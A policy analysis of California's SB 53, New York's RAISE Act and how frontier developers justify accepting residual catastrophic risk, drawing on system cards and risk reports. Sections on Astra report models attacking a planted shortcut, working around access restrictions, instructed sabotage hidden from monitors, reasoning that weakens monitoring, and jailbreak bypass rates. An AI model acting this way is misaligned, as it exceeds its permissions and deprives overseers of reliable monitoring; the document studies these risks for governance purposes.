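Under that clause, no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it seems to cover the confidential summaries too. It exempts only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. The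 trade groups had wanted the ban to cover only intentional or reckless falsehoods.

The Attorney General would have a strong case if the biology developer wrote that its filter stops almost every dangerous question when half got through in its own tests. If the developer wrote only that it considers the remaining risk acceptable, the Attorney General would have to show that this opinion was misleading, which is much harder. The ban is therefore easiest to enforce against developers that make specific claims, but SB 53 requires few such claims.

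Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer may have to pay for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. The clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they can't be fined under it. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million. The Act gives no official the power to test a model, delay its release or withdraw it, powers the AI Office has in serious cases.

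### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill was at first stricter than California's law but ended up much like it. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the enactment date as 19 December 2025. Its summary, which a second editor had not yet checked, describes a ban on releasing models that pose a risk of critical harm. According to the California committee, the version the legislature passed earlier in 2025 also required independent audits and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

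An amendment, Senate Bill S8828, then replaced the text (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes it as the final version, in effect from 1 January 2027. The Assembly's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), omits the ban and the audits. It uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and large frontier developer, and nearly the same rules on transparency reports, redactions and false statements. It doesn't require a developer to explain why it accepts a model's remaining risk either.

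The differences mostly make New York's law stricter. In New York, a developer must describe its framework "in detail", a phrase that California's final law lacks. It must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but private citizens can't sue under the state's law.

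New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay for the office. They must file a statement every two years listing their owners and contact details, or pay $1,000 for each day they fail to do so. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule. In California, a developer only has to give written notice to change the schedule. The New York office may share the summaries with other parts of government. It must produce its first annual report by 2028, a year later than California's agencies.

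The office's power to make rules could matter most for justifications, because New York might be able to use it, without passing another law, to require developers to give their reasons for accepting a risk. The New York State Assembly's text allows the office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power to make rules.

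### A common guide for reports on internal use

Both states let developers decide what to include in a summary of internal-use risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), from the AI policy research institute IAPS, proposes a single format that would serve California, New York and the EU. The guide goes beyond the legal minimum, mainly by adding a safety case, which the state laws don't require. It recommends that developers write one whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, to explain why this is acceptable.

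The developer would make one argument about a model that misbehaves on its own and another about an employee who misuses or steals a model. Each argument would cover means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, the evidence on means might show whether it could sabotage research code without its monitors noticing. Evidence on motive could come from staged tests in which the model appears to be unobserved. Evidence on opportunity could come from records of which systems the model can reach and who is watching. The developer would also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions, explain any evidence it left out, and put the details of its defences against insiders in a confidential annex.

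Delaney and colleagues propose that developers update the safety case within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermines it, and report every three months otherwise. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Without the 14-day deadline, a period that long could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries.

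The guide is less convincing in two places. It describes the existing laws as requiring reports on "residual risks", but neither state's law uses that term, and a summary of an assessment may include little about the risk that remains after safeguards. It also uses marginal risk as its standard, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what others already pose. A developer would argue that its internal use is not meaningfully riskier than publicly available AI systems and other tools. If the public models are already dangerous, an internal model that is only slightly worse could meet that standard. SB 53's exclusion for information available elsewhere doesn't count other AI models as a source, so a developer could meet the guide's standard and still have a catastrophic risk to report under California law.

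Officials would also struggle to tell whether a well-organised report was true. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that this is hard without access to the internal models and the systems around them, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because they must publish their frameworks. This seems optimistic, because a framework describes how a company assesses risk and can't reveal that the company has misreported a result. More practically, the paper suggests that developers draw on their confidential quarterly reports for public disclosures, with the sensitive parts removed. The confidentiality rules in California and New York bind the officials who receive the reports, so a developer can still publish its own.

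## Justifications that rest on limited capability or sufficient safeguards

The largest developers publish some of their reasons for accepting a model's remaining risk, mostly in system cards, although neither state requires them to. The two most common arguments are that the model isn't capable enough to be a serious danger, or that it is or may be, but safeguards reduce the danger enough.

### The two arguments

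For the hypothetical biology model, the argument from limited capability has four premises:

1. To cause a disaster with a known pathogen, a novice would need help at or above a certain level, the capability threshold.
2. The model scored below that level in tests.
3. The tests measured the abilities that matter, and the testers drew out as much as a determined user could.
4. A model below the threshold poses so little risk that the developer may release it with ordinary safeguards.

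The developer concludes that it may release the model. The first three premises are factual, and a biologist could dispute them. The fourth contains the value judgment, which the developer made when it chose the threshold, perhaps years earlier. The developer can therefore report a score of six against a threshold of eight without discussing how much risk a score of six involves.

The argument from sufficient safeguards starts where the first one fails:

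1. The model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule this out.
2. The developer has identified the routes by which serious harm could follow.
3. The safeguards block those routes, or make them slow and difficult, even for people who try to get around them.
4. The risk that gets past the safeguards is small enough to accept.

The conclusion is that the developer may release the model for as long as the safeguards hold. The fourth premise is again the value judgment, usually implied by a word like "sufficient". For example, it may be a fact that a filter stops 95% of dangerous questions, but calling that sufficient is partly a judgment about how large a chance of disaster to accept in exchange for the product.

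Many releases need both arguments. The biology model might be past the threshold for helping novices but below a higher one for helping experts invent something new. Its developer needs good safeguards against the novices and good tests to show that the experts gain little, and the release is unjustified if either fails. Safeguards can fail suddenly when someone publishes a way around them, but if a test missed an ability, it may be months before anyone notices.

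### How OpenAI turns the evidence into a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives two internal reports that roughly match the two arguments. The Capabilities Report supplies the evidence for the argument from limited capability, and the Safeguards Report supplies the evidence for the argument from sufficient safeguards.

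The public gets a shortened version of this material in the system card. One chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the capability tests, and another summarizes the Safeguards Report, leaving out details that could help attackers. OpenAI writes that the internal report informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards are "sufficient for Astra's public launch". Readers can therefore compare much of the evidence with the conclusion, but OpenAI has not published the fullest version of the argument that connects them.

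OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes more directly how the company decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk. OpenAI sorts the model's abilities into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control. The top cyber tier has nearly the same definition as Critical. The company then considers the scale and probability of harm, whether the safeguards are proportionate, and a safety margin. It may approve the model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels"; otherwise, it withholds the model until it has added further measures.

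The framework gives no example of a risk that would be too high, so it leaves as much room for judgment as the Preparedness Framework does. The safety margin is more concrete. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence that it was, because it couldn't rule that out. This is a sensible precaution, but it only changes the justification from limited capability to sufficient safeguards, without raising the standard the safeguards must meet.

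OpenAI also says a low test score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but it doesn't treat a high score as proof that the model has it, so it makes a "holistic judgment" with help from expert probing and outside evaluations. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI's document sets out no tiers and calls the company's approach "exploratory". The EU's Code of Practice requires tiers for that risk too, though OpenAI's document is only a public summary of what the company has under the Code.

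### Why OpenAI called Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

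Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

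The strongest evidence comes from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and they monitored it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra had a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

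Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra fell short. It chose the stricter label, which meant delays and more expensive safeguards. That makes the finding easier to believe than "not Critical" would have been, although the label also advertises the model's capability.

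### Where Astra falls in biology

OpenAI needs both arguments for Astra's biological risk. It treats the model as High, meaning that Astra may give novices meaningful help with known threats. It also says that Astra isn't Critical, which would mean helping experts create new threats or producing a biological threat without human intervention. The card gives a score and an "indicative threshold" for each test.

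| Level | What the model must do | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Solve virology laboratory problems | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| High | Correct errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| High | Answer questions that need hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| High | Correct errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Critical | Predict how well variants of a viral carrier assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
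| Critical | Predict how changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Predict how well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Predict mutations as a bacterial virus evolves | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

The figures in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI does this because Astra refuses many dangerous questions, and a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for ignorance. On hands-on knowledge, the adjustment moves Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. For the Critical tests, the table shows the best score OpenAI reported for any version. On three of the four, OpenAI also tested a version trained to be helpful without refusing.

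The High thresholds are based mainly on how well human experts performed, which gives them a clear meaning. In most cases, a model passes if it does about as well as the top fifth of the experts who took the test. OpenAI counts three passes out of four for Astra and treats it as High as a precaution.

The finding that Astra isn't Critical has weaker support. Three of the four tests are new. OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, calls them preliminary, and says that setting them was difficult. OpenAI had begun to replace the old tests before it started testing Astra, and Astra fell well short of each new threshold, so there is no particular sign that OpenAI adjusted the thresholds to fit the results. But when a developer first publishes a threshold alongside the score it applies to, outsiders have little way to know whether the developer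 set the threshold before seeing the score.

The Critical tests also cover only part of the threat. With help from a workshop of 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, OpenAI identified five bottlenecks that an expert would face: having the idea, designing something new, laboratory work, operational help, and automating a laboratory. All four tests concern new design. But the matching tier in the Frontier Governance Framework also includes a model that uses laboratory equipment to produce a known, regulated threat with no human help, which might require no new design. A low score on the tests would be enough to rule out a Critical threat only if every route to one required new design. OpenAI says it is expanding its assessment to cover more risk pathways.

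SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, provided some outside evidence. Astra's scores on virology questions were the highest SecureBio had recorded, and Astra was the first model it tested to design usable proteins within the limits of one task. On two other sets of biology questions, Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or somewhat worse. These results are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion, but they suggest it may hold by only a small margin.

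### What OpenAI relies on to contain Astra

Because Astra is High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, its release depends on safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate systems that monitor conversations and block harmful answers, acts against suspicious accounts, and reserves the most sensitive help for people and organisations it has vetted.

In tests without the other layers of safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests that attackers had disguised or reworded to get past its training, so about one in twelve still worked. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI used automated searches to find further ways around the safeguards and added countermeasures for these. Four private companies also tried to break the safeguards, with more information about how the safeguards responded than an ordinary customer would have. None found a bypass that met OpenAI's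 severity criteria.

For biology, OpenAI justifies tolerating some leaks by hypothesising that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help across many steps, which makes a single answer getting past one safeguard less concerning. This is plausible for a novice, but less so for a microbiologist stuck at a single step. This hypothesis matters because the leaks are not negligible. In SecureBio's tests, the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

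OpenAI's standard for sufficient safeguards at the High level is also unclear. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models it released later in September, are High in biology as well. On one set of adversarial requests for high-risk biological help, Astra refused 97.3%, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%, but OpenAI had designed the attacks to defeat its earlier models, so that figure understates how often the model would refuse in ordinary use. OpenAI gave the two cheaper models the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. No fixed refusal rate can explain why all of these models were fit for release, so the other layers of safeguards must compensate for the lower rates.

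For vetted users in an access programme called Daybreak Blue, Astra completes 92% of requests to write an attack that proves a flaw is real, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. Security workers need such attacks to decide which flaws to fix first. The case for accepting the risk of giving these users more access depends heavily on whether OpenAI has approved the right people and whether their accounts stay secure. OpenAI's threat model includes the takeover of a trusted account.

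### The risk that Astra acts on its own

OpenAI also has to justify accepting the risk that Astra does damage nobody asked for. In one test, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting shortcut, planted in the surrounding systems, that a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. In a second test, Astra worked around a warning or an access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero on the first test doesn't show that it would respect every boundary in real use. The company expanded the card's discussion of such caveats on 9 September, six days after the release.

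A second layer is a monitor that checks Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can stop a conversation when it detects possible serious misbehaviour. OpenAI concedes that the monitor may miss misbehaviour, that harm may occur before it intervenes, and that it can't automatically pause some requests made through the company's API.

This layer has become less reliable with Astra. The model tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and has more control over it. When users told models to reason in a particular way, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra did so in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage its systems and hide it, a sensitive monitor that saw everything Astra did caught nearly all the attempts. But the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes didn't rate a case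 as urgent enough to page the security team. The UK's AI Security Institute also concluded that Astra has abilities that could let it evade monitoring, although the institute had little time and didn't test whether Astra would succeed.

OpenAI accepts the weaker monitor because its alignment tests show that Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. The company says this makes it "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". This is the clearest reason for acceptance in the card, since OpenAI identifies both a risk that has grown and what it thinks outweighs that risk.

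Some of the evidence for better behaviour, however, depends on the monitor. OpenAI simulated how its own programmers use Astra and found about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour, but it looked for misbehaviour in the model's reasoning. A model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The test with the planted shortcut avoids this problem because it records what the model did. For future models, OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It plans to share more in the coming months.

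On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Much of its evidence is that Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be a strong argument if the two models were equally capable, but an attacker who gets past Astra's safeguards can use a far more capable model, the first that OpenAI has designated as Critical. The risk might therefore be higher than before even with better safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't give an estimate that would show whether it is.

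### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic similarly distinguishes known from novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, describes a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. Like OpenAI, it therefore relies on safeguards for the lower threshold and on limited capability for the higher one.

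The CB-1 finding determines which protections a model gets. Anthropic says on its transparency site that it also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and, based on its assessments, released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. This account of the company's response leaves out the fourth premise, that the risk remaining after those protections is small enough. Anthropic makes its broader case for accepting the remaining risk in its Risk Reports.

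The higher threshold has become harder to rule out. In June 2026, Anthropic judged in *Claude Fable 5* that its model Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can therefore give such actors significant help without reaching the threshold.

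Whether Mythos 5 should count as reaching CB-2 depends on how Anthropic defines that threshold, and the wording has changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording concerns models that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. It may have meant the same thing all along, but the old wording seems much closer to what Anthropic now says Mythos 5 can do. Changing a threshold can remove the need for stronger safeguards even when the model stays the same.

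Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company releases its most capable models in two forms. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with a different level of safeguards. The justification for accepting Mythos's remaining risk depends more on the finding about CB-2, because fewer safeguards would contain the harm if the finding were wrong.

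MCNAIR, an outside group, has examined that finding using the public evidence. Its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers know of is an RNA design task Anthropic introduced in May with an earlier model. Studies with people may well be better evidence, since they can show whether a real team gets further with the model's help. But they are slow and expensive, and an outsider who doubts the result can't easily repeat them.

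Anthropic sometimes argues for limited capability by comparing a model with one it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Anthropic's most capable model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic therefore produced no new Risk Report and applied Mythos Preview's risk profile to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 5, judging its risk of misaligned behaviour to be very low partly because it had judged the same of Fable 5, which is at least as capable overall.

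The shortcut is reasonable when two models are closely related, and it frees staff to work on more dangerous ones. But any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the assessments of later models, and a model that is no more capable overall could still be better at the one task that matters. The critique objects that in places "the card's reassurance outruns the evidence it can actually give", though it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

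### Google DeepMind's separate finding on acceptability

Google DeepMind's framework is built around critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes further measures. The framework pairs each level with an approach to safeguards and a recommended level of security. The developer can argue from limited capability while a model is below all of the levels, but needs to show that its safeguards are sufficient once the model reaches one.

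Google DeepMind (2025) also says that its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". These determinations would separate the fourth premise from the others and give outsiders a distinct judgment to examine. This would help only if the company published its grounds for each determination along with the result.

Google DeepMind publishes its full test results and plans for safeguards in safety reports, and summaries in its model cards, according to its *Frontier safety*. The report listed there, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers weapons information, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The company has since released newer models, and its *Model cards* includes cards for Gemini 4 Argon and several others.

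The report's finding, from November 2025, also predates the current framework. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains, including one for stealth and situational awareness, meaning abilities a model might use to avoid oversight. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, readers have to assemble the argument themselves. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* observes that the company spreads its public claim across a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. A reader who opens only the model card could miss the evidence for its conclusion.

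### xAI's test results

xAI gives its readers less of an argument. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company covers malicious use and loss of control, and tests the model's abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under its own framework. For each risk, it describes its methods and results. These can support the factual premises of either argument. They can't show why xAI considered the remaining risk small enough.

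In its earlier *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI says it will describe its methods, its results and any measures it took. Its two-sentence overview of safeguards says that it trained the model on examples of correct refusals, gave it a standing reminder of the safety policy, and filtered what users sent through the API. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI explains which attackers it had in mind, how it tried to defeat each layer of safeguards, and where the monitoring falls short. With xAI's description, an outsider could test whether the model refuses a dangerous request, but would struggle to say what the company expected the filter to stop.

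xAI's choice of what to test raises a further problem for the argument from limited capability. Customers can use Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several working together, and unless the card states otherwise, xAI tested the single agent. If several agents can finish a task that defeats one, a low score for the single agent won't show that the product as a whole is below the threshold.

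## Justifications that rest on comparison with other developers or on benefits

A developer can admit that its model adds some danger and still argue for releasing it. It may claim that other companies' models already create most of the same danger, so withholding its own would change little. Or it may claim that the benefits of the model, or of the company's position at the frontier, are worth the risk. Both claims depend on facts about the world outside the company. Most of what outsiders know about how these arguments work in practice comes from Anthropic, which has published rules for making these arguments and written two Risk Reports under those rules.

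### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) measures both the marginal and the absolute risk of each danger. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's own systems add to the danger from others, and absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Marginal and absolute risk can differ greatly. Suppose three companies offer equally capable biology models with equally weak filters. The yearly chance of a disaster is 1% if at least one of the models is available, and 0.1% if none is. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would leave the chance at 1%, so each has a marginal risk of zero. But the three models together account for nine-tenths of the risk. On the absolute measure, each company would have to defend the full 1%.

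The absolute measure also needs less information. To make a marginal claim, the biology developer must know how well its competitors' models explain failed experiments, how often their filters fail, and whether a user it turned away would go elsewhere. It can try a competitor's public product, but it can't see how the competitor monitors accounts, what its unpublished tests found, or what it will release next month.

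Models used only by a company's own staff are even harder to compare. On 14 August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had described an unreleased model, Model 2, which its staff already used heavily for coding and other work. A competitor comparing its own research models with Anthropic's in July could easily have left out Model 2.

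A marginal claim can also become false without any change to the model. If the other two companies repair their filters, the third offers the easiest route to a weapon, and its justification no longer holds. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to list conditions like this in advance.

A deeper problem is that competitors react to what a developer does. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer who publishes as thezvi, reviewed Anthropic's August report section by section in *Anthropic Risk Report*. By his account, Anthropic acknowledges that its work speeds up other developers, who train models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their own research, pick up Anthropic's ideas, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible. A developer that assumes its competitors' models would be the same without it may therefore be attributing some of its own influence to them.

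Developers can limit these problems by measuring a model against a baseline from a fixed date. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's new release then can't make a model look less capable. But the baseline is used only to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the developer can still cite its competitors when deciding whether to accept the risk.

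### Why Anthropic gave up its absolute commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The third version dropped this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it can't commit by itself to the industry-wide measures.

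The argument for the change is that stopping could leave the world less safe than continuing, because total risk depends on every developer. On this view, if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

This is a serious argument, but it only works if other developers would carry on. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". On the day Anthropic published its August report, Axios noted that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because of its possible cyber abilities. That delay shows that a developer can't assume its competitors will press ahead, although it doesn't show that OpenAI would have matched a long pause at Anthropic. For the argument to work, the company that carries on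 must also be more careful than those that would take its place, which can't be true of every developer even though each can believe it about itself.

The research institute GovAI concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about such constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

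Anthropic replaced the old commitment with narrower promises about "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, delaying if necessary.

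Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether either promise applies. If it knows too little about competitors, it is free to proceed, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances as well. Its promises to delay are binding only when there is "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, but to justify proceeding on the grounds that its marginal risk is small, it need only report "what we know" about them.

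### What a Risk Report must contain

Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, requires Anthropic to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, and to discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. Anthropic must then assess the overall risk and, finally, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, in what the policy calls a risk-benefit determination. The report must also discuss whether decisions made since the previous report to start using certain models internally still look reasonable.

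Anthropic must explain more if it concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is lower. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, and describe what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

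If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, both the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the Risk Report, instead of only hearing about the decision afterwards. Executives therefore can't proceed on their own authority when the case rests largely on a comparison with competitors.

How often the rule applies will depend on Anthropic's own judgments. Anthropic decides what counts as a major role, and it must do the extra analysis only if it has judged the industry's absolute risk to be high. If it rates every risk "low", it can avoid both the extra analysis and the extra approval. The meaning of "low" therefore matters a great deal, and thezvi doubts that Anthropic has strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium".

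### The February determination

The February report concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and covered four threats. These were sabotage by the model, the automation of research and development (R&D), the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Anthropic rated none of them higher than "low".

The company described the benefits in a separate part of the report, and most of them come from its being a frontier developer. It argued that it can direct AI toward especially useful work, show other companies that safety practices are affordable, and speak about AI with credibility it would otherwise lack. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and software connectors for scientific work, which more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It also listed safety tools that others had adopted,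 its support for SB 53, and its research on how AI affects jobs.

The determination follows in two sentences. In the first, Anthropic says it believes the risks are low for each threat, with the caveat that it finds its effect on the speed of AI progress hard to analyse. In the second, which carries the company's final judgment, it says that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because this work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. The second sentence opens with "while we believe" but never completes the contrast. This is probably an editing slip, since the same statement in the report's summary has no "while".

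Anthropic lists the benefits in this report but doesn't weigh them. It doesn't estimate how large they are, or how many would remain if the company sold a less capable model or released its models six months later. A discount for nonprofits, for example, doesn't require the world's most advanced model. The company recognises that it could have a positive impact in other ways, and says it doesn't want to preserve its position "at all costs", but it doesn't say what would justify giving that position up.

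The determination also covers the company's activities as a whole, so readers will find little in it about whether releasing Opus 4.6 in particular was worth the risk.

Anthropic discusses benefits only briefly because it considers the risks low, and it expects the discussion to matter more "if and when risks rise". This is reasonable up to a point, because even modest benefits can justify a very small risk. But it makes the determination only as reliable as the four ratings, and METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did not think the report adequately supported one of them.

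The ratings also don't provide an overall assessment by themselves. Four separate dangers that each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe would together have a nearly 8% chance of causing one. Anthropic reported that each risk was low, then applied the cost-benefit test without discussing the combined risk.

### What changed in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The accounts of the report give these ratings:

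| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated R&D | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because its models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. thezvi reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. In its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also refers to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

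Anthropic also later changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", after it discovered a long gap in the coverage of its misuse classifiers. The February determination could still hold, since it had claimed only "low" risk. But the company had been wrong about one of the four ratings its case depended on, and no outsider had the information to notice.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's R&D rating has changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes the rating as staying at "low", with less conviction than before. The February table lists it as "very low", so the rating seems to have risen a step. The post also says that Anthropic's best tests of this ability no longer distinguish between its strongest models. The company's other evidence points to growing but incomplete automation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk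 Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems, and that AI has made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Two thresholds had changed between the reports, including the one for novel weapons, which Anthropic had reworded in May. thezvi accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main route to consider but worries about considering no others. The wording on damage, by contrast, became broader. In February, Anthropic described weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the July policy includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19.

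A model crosses Anthropic's R&D threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A July revision clarified the second test. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI's help, and AI restores the old rate, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because nothing suggests that progress will keep accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold intended to detect runaway improvement, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing it. The revision probably didn't decide the August result, since Anthropic said its research had not doubled in speed even compared with working without AI.

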